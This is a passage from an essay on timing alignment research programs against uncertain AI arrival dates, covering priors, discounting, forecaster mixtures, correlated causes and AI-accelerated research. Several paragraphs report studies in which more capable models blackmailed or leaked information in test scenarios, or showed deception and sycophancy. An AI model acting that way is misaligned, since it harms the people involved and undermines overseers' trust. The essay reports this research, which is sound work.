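*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) used the same reasoning to estimate when AGI would arrive. It started from Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success and that all values of this chance are equally likely before any attempts. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2). If each year of AI research since 1956 counts as an attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020. The rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance that AGI arrives in the following year and a 20% chance that it arrives by 2036.

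Davidson rejected this result because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. He replaced the initial 50% with a much lower chance, 1/N, which he based on the record of other ambitious technologies. His central estimate was 1 in 300, although he considered all his arguments for it fairly weak. After n failures, the chance of success in the next attempt is

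1 / (N + n/v),

where v determines how strongly each failure lowers the estimate. With v = 1 this is the expected hazard of the b/(b + t) curve, except that it moves in yearly steps. In the full report on the website of Open Philanthropy, the funder that employed Davidson, a table for N = 300 gives a 50% chance that AGI takes more than 300 years, 33% for 600 years and 20% for 1,200. The illustrative curve has the same values at years 8, 16 and 32.

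The effect of past failures depends on how hard the problem looked at the start. With N = 300, 64 failures reduce the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence against building it soon. With b = 8, another eight years without arrival would halve the expected hazard. A planner who sets b from a current forecast has already included the failures since 1956, so counting them again would be a mistake.

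Counting calendar years since 1956 can't produce a median of 8 years, because with v = 1 the 70 failures so far put b above 70. To get b = 8, a forecaster has to start the count later, count effort instead of years, or use evidence from AI systems themselves. Davidson tried the first two. When he defined an attempt as a fixed percentage increase in research effort or computing power, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8% or 15%, and a late start with a high initial chance brought it to 28%. He deliberately left out evidence from AI systems, so his overall estimate of 8% by 2036 was a starting point to revise with other evidence and is not a useful forecast for 2026.

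The same omission limits the claim that every year without arrival should lower the estimated hazard. Davidson's framework counts a year of rapid progress and a year of stagnation equally as failures. A forecaster who sees AI research accelerate, as METR reported was happening at Anthropic, may reasonably end the year with a higher estimate.

### The same result in economics

Economists and biologists reached the same formula by studying discounting. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, asked why people in experiments discount near delays more steeply than distant ones. In an example from Fedus and colleagues, many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365. Sozou showed that a constant risk of losing the reward can explain this reversal only if the size of the risk is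 unknown. If the risk has an exponential distribution, the value of a reward falls as 1/(1 + kt), which is the b/(b + t) curve with k = 1/b.

A funder who doesn't know the hazard should show a similar reversal. Suppose one program takes 4 years and another takes 12 but is worth 1.5 times as much. If both start today, the quick program has the higher expected value, 0.67 against 0.60. If neither can start for ten years, the slow program has the higher expected value, 0.40 against 0.36. It will still be the better choice if AI hasn't arrived by then, because the funder will have learned that the hazard is probably low. With a known hazard, the quick program would be better in both cases. An uncertain funder should therefore plan to move towards slower programs if time passes without transformative AI.

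Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, studied projects such as limiting climate change, whose benefits arrive over centuries. Nobody knows which interest rate will apply that far ahead. Weitzman argued that economists should average the discount factors (the present value of a future dollar under each possible rate), not the rates themselves. High-rate scenarios contribute less to this average the further ahead the date is, so the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible one.

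In the example with AI hazards of 20% and 2%, the effective hazard likewise falls from 11% at first to 4% after ten years and very close to 2% after 30. The value of a very slow program depends almost entirely on the lowest hazard that the forecaster takes seriously. Freeman, Groom and Pizer trace declining discount rates of this kind to Weitzman's work and note that the UK and France have adopted them.

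The effect requires persistent uncertainty about the AI hazard. According to *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), the distant future deserves a lower discount rate when the uncertain rate is highly correlated over time. If the hazard were drawn afresh each year from the exponential distribution with b = 8, each year would have an 8/9 chance of passing without transformative AI, and the 16-year program would have a 15% chance of finishing in time instead of 33%. Uncertainty about how hard transformative AI is to build lasts for decades and produces a heavy tail, unlike uncertainty about whether next year will happen to bring a breakthrough.

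### Averaging forecasters

A planner who can't tell which forecaster is right is in the same position as someone facing an unknown hazard. In his essay for Forethought, Ord suggests that mixing the distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil is a reasonable approach. This means averaging their survival functions year by year, weighted by how much the planner trusts each forecaster.

Suppose one forecaster has a median of 4 years, another has a median of 24, both assume a constant hazard, and the planner trusts them equally. The 16-year program's chance of being in time is

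S(16) = (50% × 6%) + (50% × 63%) = 35%.

The slower forecaster supplies nine tenths of this. The next table compares the mixture with two shortcuts.

| Method | Resulting median | S(16) | S(32) | S(64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the survival functions | 8.7 years | 35% | 20% | 8% |
| Average the medians | 14 years | 45% | 20% | 4% |
| Average the hazards | 6.9 years | 20% | 4% | 0.2% |

Averaging the medians overestimates S(16), underestimates S(64), and is about right for S(32) only by coincidence. It also hides that most of the probability at year 16 comes from the slower forecaster. If the faster forecaster's median moved from 4 years to 2, the mixture's S(16) would fall only from 35% to 32%. If instead the planner's trust in the slower forecaster fell from a half to a quarter, S(16) would fall to 20%. Anyone assessing a slow program should therefore spend most of their effort judging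 whether the slower forecaster is credible.

Reporting only what the median expert thinks can remove the tail. If three forecasters have constant hazards and medians of 4, 6 and 24 years, the median of their S(16) values is 16%, but the mean is 28%. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that published curves from a large survey of AI researchers depend on choices like this one. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts had to fit a distribution to each person's answers and then combine the distributions into a single curve, and both steps required judgement.

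The weights also have to change as time passes. Davidson illustrates this with a button that either has a 50% chance of making a sound at each press or never makes one. Alex thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and never revises the weights. He therefore gives every press a 25% chance of making a sound, which implies a 58% chance of a sound within three presses. This contradicts his belief that there is a 50% chance the button never works, which limits the chance of ever hearing a sound to 50%. A planner who gives the two AI forecasters equal weight today should give the slower one 76% of the weight after eight years if transformative AI has not arrived and there is no other evidence.

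### How far to trust the tail

The late part of a forecast is the least tested. Nobody can score a forecast of S(32) made today until 2058, and a good record of forecasting next year's benchmarks is little evidence that it is accurate. Survey answers often stop well before the end of the distribution. According to *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, the median expert gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and 80% by 2103, with no date for the remaining 20%.

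Davidson says he has no strong intuitions about tail probabilities, and his results show how much they depend on technical choices. Two of his models each give a 67% chance that AGI takes more than 150 years. The one that counts calendar years leaves 20% of the probability beyond year 1,200, while the one that counts percentage increases in research effort, with the number of researchers constant after 2100, leaves 56%. A planner cannot determine from the evidence available now which model is right.

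The tail of the b/(b + t) curve with b = 8 depends heavily on very low hazards. The curve implies a 15% chance that the true hazard is below 2% a year, and those cases supply more than half of the 20% chance that AI has not arrived by year 32. A planner who thinks such low hazards are implausible, given current investment in AI, should not use this curve for a 32-year program. The problem is smaller for a 16-year program, because those cases supply less than two fifths of the chance that AI has not arrived by year 16.

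A related objection comes from a critique of the astrophysicist Richard Gott's rule for predicting how long something will last from its present age. The rule gives something that has lasted A years a chance of A/(A + t) of lasting another t years, which is the same curve. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* points out that the rule gave Gott, then aged 46, a one in three chance of living beyond 139. The rule goes wrong because it ignores what everybody knows about human lifespans, so the calculation should include known time scales from the start.

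AI has no time scale as well established as that, but a planner can include a minimum hazard, such as 1% a year. With that minimum and the median still at 8 years, S(16) falls from 33% to 32%, S(32) from 20% to 17%, and S(64) from 11% to 7%.

A minimum hazard also keeps expected totals finite. Schultheis and colleagues prove that when a is 1 or less, a reward that never falls below some positive amount per year has an infinite expected total. The average wait for AI is infinite under the b/(b + t) curve for the same reason. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* describes a similar problem in climate economics, where an infinitesimal probability of discount rates near zero pushes expected damages towards infinity. A program with a single completion date avoids the problem, because S(t) can't exceed 100%. But a planner who adds up yearly benefits until AI arrives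 needs a minimum hazard or a final date to keep the total finite.

### Whether the program lasts that long

Even if AI takes 32 years to arrive, the program may no longer exist or matter by then. Its founders may retire, its funder may change priorities, or its subject may become obsolete. If these risks together amount to 3% a year and are independent of AI's arrival, a program has a 61% chance of lasting 16 years and a 38% chance of lasting 32. Under the b/(b + t) curve, the chance of a useful result before AI arrives then falls from 33% to 20% for the 16-year program, and from 20% to about 8% for the 32-year one. This removes most of what the longer program gained from the heavy tail.

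Some kinds of research also become less relevant if transformative AI arrives late. Ord notes that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote, and he expects the leading companies, the core technology and the political situation to have changed greatly by 2035. He recommends less enthusiasm for approaches tailored to today's world. This counts against a long program to reverse-engineer current neural networks, which would have time to finish mainly if AI arrives late, when developers may have moved on to a different technology. The value of human intelligence amplification depends much less on which kind of AI eventually works.

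### Reporting more than one tail

A small change in the tail can reverse the ranking of two programs. Suppose a 32-year program is worth ten times as much as a 4-year one if finished in time. With a known constant hazard and an 8-year median, the 4-year program has a 71% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives and the 32-year program has a 6.25% chance, so the 4-year program is better. If the planner adds a 2% chance that transformative AI never arrives, the median moves by only three months, but the 32-year program's chance rises to 8.1%, which makes it the better choice. Few forecasters could say confidently whether to include that 2%. Davidson's central estimate began with a 10% chance that AGI was impossible.

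The remedy is to calculate every result under at least three tail shapes with the same median:

1. Fix the median. This is safer than fixing a late date, because a small change in a late probability can move a heavy-tailed curve's early part a long way. In the b/(b + t) curve, lowering S(32) from 20% to 10% moves the median from 8 years to 3.6.
2. Calculate the in-time probability with a thin tail, a known constant hazard and an unknown hazard.
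3. For each curve, work out how much more valuable the slow program must be to match the best quick alternative.
4. If the ranking changes between curves, publish all the results and the value of S(t) at which it changes.

The next table does this for the illustrative median of 8 years. The thin tail uses the rising hazard from the earlier comparison. The last two columns show how valuable each slower program must be, as a multiple of the value of a 4-year program.

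| Tail | S(4) | S(16) | S(32) | Value needed, 16-year program | Value needed, 32-year program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising hazard | 84% | 6% | 0.002% | 13 times | 55,000 times |
| Known constant hazard | 71% | 25% | 6% | 2.8 times | 11 times |
| Unknown hazard, a = 4 | 70% | 28% | 10% | 2.5 times | 6.6 times |
| Unknown hazard, a = 1 | 67% | 33% | 20% | 2.0 times | 3.3 times |

For the 16-year program, uncertainty about a constant hazard lowers the required value only from 2.8 times to 2.0 times. Whether the hazard keeps rising matters far more. For the 32-year program, the required value varies more than threefold even among the three curves that assume a constant hazard.

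The funder can ask forecasters directly whether S(t) is above the value at which the ranking changes. With an 8-year median, the 32-year program, which is worth ten times as much as the quick one, is the better choice if S(32) exceeds about 7%. The threshold is lower for someone who expects AI sooner, because the quick program is then less likely to finish too. The log-normal curve fitted to Kokotajlo's forecast gives 50% for S(4) and about 7% for S(32), so the 32-year program is the better choice under that curve even though its median is only 4 years. But year 32 is later than the last date in his forecast, so the funder should ask him for his own estimate of S(32) before relying on the 7%.

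## Causes that affect both research speed and AI progress

For a program with a median completion time of 16 years and AI with a median arrival time of 8, the 28% probability of finishing in time is based on the assumption that the two dates are independent, which they probably aren't. A surge of investment would bring transformative AI closer and also enrich many of the people who fund alignment research. If AI progress stalled, some of that money would disappear, so the program would slow down when it had more time to finish.

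### What moves the two dates

The correlation between the program's finish date and the arrival date of transformative AI can range from −1 to 1. It is positive if the program tends to finish early when AI arrives early, and negative if it tends to finish early when AI arrives late.

| Cause | Research program | Transformative AI | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment boom that enriches donors | Faster | Sooner | Positive |
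| Cheaper computing power | Faster, if the work needs experiments | Sooner | Positive |
| More skilled people entering both fields | Faster | Sooner | Positive |
| Better software tools | Faster | Sooner | Positive |
| Better models to experiment on | Faster, if the work studies real systems | Sooner | Positive |
| Alignment results that also improve capabilities | Faster | Sooner | Positive |
| AI companies hiring alignment researchers away | Slower | Sooner, or no change | Negative |
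| Public alarm about AI | Faster | Probably later | Negative |

The entries depend on the research program. Cheap computing power helps a theorist only a little, and it doesn't speed up a program that has to wait for children to grow up. Software tools now include AI systems that do part of the research, and their effect is large enough to need a separate calculation.

The direction of public alarm's effect is the hardest to determine. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, predicted that a major "wake-up moment" was likely within one to three years. He based this on finance and social media, where insiders knew about the dangers years before the public did. Such alarm would probably raise spending on alignment and might lead governments to slow AI down. But Fox also describes the reaction to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as nervous and often erratic,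 with misleading comparisons to Sputnik. Alarm about a foreign rival could lead governments to speed AI up instead.

### Money, people and access to models

Funding provides the clearest evidence of a shared cause. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders have committed to giving away 80% of their wealth. The company was worth $380 billion in mid-February, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Its value reached $1.5 trillion when it went public, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts the founders' pledge at $112 billion. The same shares would have been worth about $28 billion at the February price, and a fall in the price would shrink the pledge just as quickly.

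Only part of this money will go to alignment, since global health and animal welfare charities are also hoping for some of it. It will also arrive slowly. KSL reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, and quotes the head of a philanthropic organisation saying that such money is hard to put to use. A boom may therefore speed up AI well before it speeds up alignment research.

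The number of skilled people has grown in technical AI safety, but far more slowly than at the leading AI companies. About 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, counting only staff at organisations that focus on it. The leading AI companies at least doubled their staff each year.

The two dates are correlated only if the safety field grows faster than expected in the same futures in which AI advances faster than expected. Growth in both isn't enough, because a planner who expects it should already have included it in the medians. A few years of headcounts therefore aren't enough to establish a correlation. The rise in Anthropic's value is better evidence, because one change in investors' expectations increased both the money the company could raise and the money its founders could give away.

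When AI companies hire alignment researchers, they can delay a research program and bring transformative AI sooner. Safety organisations are short of senior people who can supervise newcomers, so losing one of them to a company may slow several people's work. The loss to alignment as a whole is smaller if the researcher continues the same work at the company. A program in foundational theory is at greater risk than one in interpretability, because a company has less reason to continue the theoretical work.

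Empirical research depends more directly on AI progress when it needs access to better models. Observer's *Eric Schmidt’s $10 Million Bet on A.I. Safety* (2025) describes a program that gives safety researchers grants of up to $500,000, computing power and access to AI models. Its head, Michael Belinsky, wanted them to study current systems rather than the problems of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers who follow this advice can study a new kind of behaviour only after developers build a model that shows it. If AI advances slowly, they have more time but wait longer for the models they need.

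### Whether safety improves with capability

General progress in AI might also make models safer without any separate effort, which would link the two dates very closely. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 26 chat models. It gave each model a general capability score based on 12 benchmarks, then checked whether higher-scoring models also did better on safety benchmarks.

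The correlation with capability depended on what the benchmark tested. It was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it avoids common misconceptions. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was about 0.68. More capable models tended to do worse at resisting sycophancy, the habit of repeating the user's preferred answer (−0.67), and on MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games (−0.50).

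Later studies mostly support this distinction between knowledge and behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its user rating. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models and found that scores on privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks fell as capability rose. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, those that scored higher on knowledge tests avoided these actions less often, with a correlation of −0.44. With 40 models the correlation was −0.16, and the change could be due to chance.

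Wang and colleagues also found that models from different developers differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. This suggests that developers' choices affect safety separately from capability, although the cause of the differences can't be established from this study. The benchmarks are also imperfect. Desai and colleagues found that pairs of benchmarks that used AI judges ranked models more similarly than pairs that were supposed to measure the same concept.

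These results are a reason not to assume that AI progress will finish an alignment program as a by-product. If more capable models behave worse, faster AI progress could add to the work that remains, which would make the correlation between the dates negative. But none of these coefficients is an estimate of that correlation, because they compare finished models and don't measure how quickly anyone completes research.

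### Adding a correlation to the formula

When both times are log-normal, a correlation adds one term to the formula for independent dates:

P(X < T) = Φ( ln(median of T / median of X) / √(σ_T² + σ_X² − 2ρσ_Tσ_X) ).

Here ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the two times, whose joint distribution must be a two-dimensional bell curve. The standard deviations of the logarithms are still 1 for AI's arrival and 0.6 for the program. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the quantity under the square root from 1.36 to 0.76, which has a root of 0.87. Dividing −0.69 by 0.87 gives −0.80, and Φ(−0.80) is 0.21.

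The next table repeats this for other correlations and for a 4-year program with the same spread.

| Correlation | In-time probability, 16-year median | In-time probability, 4-year median |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| 0 | 28% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 86% |

The 16-year program is expected to finish after AI arrives, so it finishes first only if it goes unusually fast, AI is unusually late, or both. A positive correlation makes these mismatches rarer because the two dates tend to be early or late together. Suppose AI arrives in year 22, which is late for this forecast. If the dates are independent, the program's median is still 16 years, and it has a 70% chance of having finished. With a correlation of 0.8, whatever delayed AI has probably delayed the program too, so its median rises to 26 years and its chance of having finished falls to 32%.

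The 4-year program is likely to finish before AI arrives. It finishes too late only if research goes slowly relative to AI progress, and positive correlation makes that less likely. A program with the same 8-year median as AI has a 50% chance of finishing first at any correlation. If the main shared causes move both dates in the same direction, assuming independence therefore overstates the chances of slow programs and understates those of quick ones.

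### Equal speed-ups don't change the order

Suppose that at today's speeds the program would take A years and AI would take B years, and that a shared cause multiplies both speeds by Z. Then the program takes X = A/Z years and AI takes T = B/Z years, so the program finishes first exactly when A is smaller than B, whatever the value of Z. This holds even if Z changes from year to year, because it still multiplies both speeds equally.

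If a boom doubles the speed of both alignment research and AI progress, the median time to finish the research program falls from 16 years to 8, and the median time to transformative AI falls from 8 years to 4. The probability that the research finishes in time stays at 28%. It changes only if the boom speeds up one by a larger factor than the other.

| Effect of the boom | Median completion | Median AI arrival | In-time probability |
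|---|---|---|---|
| Both speeds double | 8 years | 4 years | 28% |
| Program 2 times as fast, AI 1.5 times | 8 years | 5.3 years | 36% |
| Program 1.5 times as fast, AI 2 times | 10.7 years | 4 years | 20% |
| Program unchanged, AI 2 times as fast | 16 years | 4 years | 12% |

The earlier result, that a positive correlation lowers the slow program's chances, differs from this one because it assumes that both forecasts already allow for the shared cause. With a correlation of 0.5 and unchanged spreads, the shared cause accounts for 0.30 of the program's log variance of 0.36 and 0.30 of AI's variance of 1. Only the remaining 0.06 and 0.70 can change which comes first, and they add up to the 0.76 in the formula. If the forecasts had left the cause out, the planner would have to widen both spreads as well as add the correlation. These changes would cancel, and the answer would stay at 28%.

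Published AI forecasts presumably allow for uncertain investment, so keeping their spread fixed is usually right. In this example, however, a cause that shifts both dates equally can't produce a correlation above 0.6, because at 0.6 it already explains all of the uncertainty in the program's date. A correlation of 0.8 requires a cause that shifts AI's date more than the program's.

Fixed waits also keep equal speedups in research and AI progress from cancelling out. In the version of the example with exactly 16 years of work, a constant hazard and a two-year adoption lag, the in-time probability is 21%. If both speeds double but adoption still takes two years, the probability falls to 18%, because the lag takes up a larger part of the time before AI arrives. The drop is larger for a program with a longer fixed wait, such as one that depends on children growing up.

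The same comparison applies to alignment results that also improve capabilities. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between models' capabilities and their scores on MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers match human preferences. People prefer more capable assistants, so research that raises these scores may also bring transformative AI closer. A result that speeds up both the program and AI progress by 10% doesn't change which finishes first.

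Even if a result helps alignment more than capabilities, it improves the program's chances only if it shortens the steps that determine when the program finishes. In Soares's toy model, those steps are the pieces that take 25 years.

### Why the correlation can't be measured

Statisticians have studied a similar difficulty in medicine. When an animal could die from several causes, an experimenter sees only when it dies and from which cause. Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved that such data can't determine how the causes are related. Even with perfect data, infinitely many joint distributions fit equally well, and one of them always treats the causes as independent, so the good fit of a model that assumes independence isn't evidence that the causes are independent.

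The error from assuming independence can be large. In an example by Tsiatis, the chance of escaping two causes of death until ages t₁ and t₂ is

e^(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂).

The last term makes the causes dependent. If the cause with rate 0.1 were the only one, an animal would have a 37% chance of surviving to age 10. An analyst who assumed the causes were independent would calculate 14% from the deaths observed in the experiment, no matter how many animals it included.

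Planners need the correlation because they have to estimate the probability that the program finishes before AI arrives from two separate forecasts. If they could observe thousands of histories, they could simply count the share in which the program finished first. But there is only one history, and they won't learn the program's completion date from it if AI arrives first.

Extra information about each case can sometimes solve the problem. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which measured characteristics of the subjects make the joint distribution identifiable. Alignment programs differ in funding, staff and methods, but transformative AI will arrive only once for all of them, so comparing them can't show how research speed varies with the arrival date.

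The two forecasts alone set only wide limits on the chance that the program finishes in time. By year 9, AI has a 55% chance of having arrived and the 16-year program has a 17% chance of having finished. AI therefore has at least a 38% chance of coming first, however the two dates are related, so the program has at most a 62% chance of finishing in time. The same comparison at later dates puts the minimum for that chance at about 1%. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, discuss related limits, due to Peterson, for a machine that can fail in two ways. In that problem, the engineer knows which failure came first and wants to find the distribution of each failure time.

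The correlation formula gives a narrower range, from 4% at a correlation of 1 to 33% at −1. The range is narrower only because the formula assumes a particular shape for the joint distribution, which no data can confirm. A planner who picks a correlation of 0.3 because it sounds moderate is guessing both the shape and the correlation.

### Using named scenarios

Tsiatis concluded that a realistic answer requires a closer study of the biology. For a research program, this means asking who would pay for it after a stock market crash, or which of its staff an AI company would want to hire. People can investigate such questions, and the answers translate into scenarios:

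1. Name a few futures that would change the speed of the program or of AI, and give each a probability. They must not overlap, and the probabilities must add up to 100%.
2. Estimate both medians and both spreads within each future. These spreads should be narrower than the overall ones, because the differences between scenarios already account for part of the uncertainty.
3. Calculate the in-time probability within each future, treating the dates as independent once the shared cause is fixed.
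4. Average the results, weighted by the probabilities of the futures.
5. Check that the scenarios together roughly reproduce the original forecasts for the two dates. If they don't, adjust them.

The next table applies this to the 16-year program, using invented figures like the rest of the example. Within each scenario, the log standard deviation is 0.8 for AI's arrival and 0.5 for the program. Combined, the scenarios come close to the original medians and spreads.

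| Scenario | Probability | Median AI arrival | Median completion | In-time probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom, with more money for the program | 35% | 5 years | 12 years | 18% | 6.2% |
| Boom, in which companies hire its researchers | 25% | 5 years | 21 years | 6% | 1.6% |
| Slump in AI investment and donations | 25% | 18 years | 24 years | 38% | 9.5% |
| Public alarm that slows AI and funds alignment | 15% | 14 years | 10 years | 64% | 9.6% |
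| Total | 100% | | | | 27% |

The total is almost the same as the 28% for independent dates, and the overall correlation is only about 0.1, because the effects of the shared causes nearly cancel in this example. The boom with more money and the slump raise the correlation, while hiring and public alarm lower it. A planner who saw only the coefficient might conclude that the dates are nearly unrelated, even though the program's chances range from 6% to 64% across these cases.

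Better information about the probability of public alarm could change the estimate. That scenario has a probability of only 15% but accounts for more than a third of the program's chance of finishing in time. If the planner moves ten percentage points of probability from public alarm to the boom with more money, the program's total chance falls from 27% to 22%. A funder could also try to raise the chance by offering the researchers long contracts. If these kept the team together and gave the hiring scenario the same 12-year median as the other boom, the total would rise from 27% to 30%.

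## Alignment research accelerated by AI

In the illustrative example, 16 research-years of work take 16 calendar years because the example assumes that research always runs at today's speed. AI systems already write code and run experiments for alignment researchers, and they will probably do much more shortly before transformative AI arrives. A planner can account for this help by estimating how many research-years of work the program will complete before then, rather than how many calendar years will pass.

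### Research-years gained before arrival

The speed-up window is the period before arrival in which AI makes alignment research markedly faster. If the window lasts L years and research runs k times as fast during it, the program completes k × L research-years in a period that would otherwise have given it L. It gains

(k − 1) × L research-years.

With k = 5 and L = 2, the gain is 8 research-years. If AI arrives in year 10, for example, the program completes 8 research-years before the window and 10 during it, for a total of 18, and it needs only 16. The program now finishes in time if AI takes more than 8 years to arrive, so with a constant hazard its probability of finishing in time rises from 25% to 50%. The next table gives the result for other values.

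| Speed-up, k | Window of 6 months | Window of 1 year | Window of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 27% | 30% |
| 3 | 27% | 30% | 35% |
| 5 | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| 8 | 34% | 46% | 84% |

The table assumes that the window has not opened yet and that research runs at the full speed-up throughout. A gradual speed-up is more likely. If the speed rose steadily from 1 to 5 over two years, it would average 3, and the probability of finishing in time would be 35% instead of 50%.

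AI help matters most to a forecaster who expects the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving to rise. Under the rising hazard described earlier, 8 extra research-years increase the program's chance of finishing in time from 6% to 50%, compared with an increase from 39% to 50% under the falling hazard.

An adoption lag can cancel the whole gain from faster research. With a two-year lag, the effective deadline falls just as a two-year window of faster research opens, so the probability of finishing in time stays at 21%. With a three-year window, the program could use one year of faster research, and the probability would be 30%. AI might also shorten the lag by doing some of the engineering. If it halved the lag to one year, the probability with a two-year window would be 32%.

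The gain of 8 research-years is also smaller than it looks, because AI speeds up capabilities research too, and many published arrival dates already allow for that. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, the order of the two dates doesn't change. A planner who combines an accelerated AI forecast with a program at today's speed therefore underestimates the program. But if capabilities research runs five times as fast for two years and alignment research only 1.67 times as fast, developers make ten years of progress at today's speed, while the program completes 3.3 research-years instead of the 10 it would have completed with an equal speedup.

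### How slow steps limit the whole program

A figure like 1.67 arises when AI speeds up only part of the work. If a share q of the program's time goes into steps that AI makes k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed is

1 / (1 − q + q/k).

This formula is Amdahl's law from computer science. When AI makes half of the work five times as fast, a research-year takes 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 calendar years, so the program runs 1.67 times as fast. Over a two-year window, it gains only 1.3 extra research-years, and its probability of finishing in time rises from 25% to 28%. Even if AI did its half of the work instantly, the program would run only twice as fast, and the probability would be 30%.

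| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed if that share is 5 times as fast | In-time probability | Overall speed if that share is 20 times as fast | In-time probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 28% | 1.9 | 29% |
| 80% | 2.8 | 34% | 4.2 | 43% |
| 90% | 3.6 | 39% | 6.9 | 69% |

Making AI four times as powerful adds about one percentage point to the chance of finishing in time if AI can help with only half of the work, and 30 points if it can help with 90%. For most programs, the planner should therefore study the slow steps first.

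The successive rounds of theoretical insight that Soares describes are one kind of slow step. AI could in principle shorten these rounds, because it may think faster than people as well as outnumber them, but only if its ideas are good enough for the next round to build on.

The time humans need to check results also limits how much AI can speed up a research program. If experts need a tenth of a year to check what used to be a year's work, the program can run at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI produces results.

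Other steps take calendar time because of what researchers are studying. AI might help biologists design better experiments, but faster analysis won't help a reprogenetics program finish in time if the children involved are still growing up when transformative AI arrives.

The order of the work also matters. The formula assumes that the program mixes fast and slow steps evenly. Suppose it instead does its 8 research-years of slow steps first and leaves the 8 that AI can speed up until last. With k = 5 and L = 2, it then finishes in time if transformative AI takes more than 9.6 years to arrive, which raises its chance of finishing in time from 28% to 44%. Researchers should therefore start with the steps that AI is least likely to speed up, unless those steps depend on results from the fast ones.

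### Results on well-defined problems

AI is already fast at alignment research when a computer can score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small AI models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, received a score on three to five public benchmarks and tried again.

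The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*. They also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for that long cost about $130, while the researchers earned $150 an hour each. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

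These figures don't provide a value for k, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were lucky. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the two results as directly comparable. To measure k, they would have to give human teams the same computing power and chance to iterate. But a small human team could hardly try 150 training methods in two days, so k is probably large for this kind of work.

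Another of their experiments is closer to what an AI company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. The corrected model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covers only those ten, and nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. The title of Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), omits "well-characterized", an important qualification because the agents need a benchmark that already measures the problem.

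Company data on everyday research are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace, so it is not an estimate of k either.

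Other figures in the same report suggest a bottleneck. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main limit on progress. Its data cover all the company's research, so they don't show whether alignment research has sped up more or less than the rest.

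### Results on open-ended and conceptual work

Agents do much worse when they have to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees, additional computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

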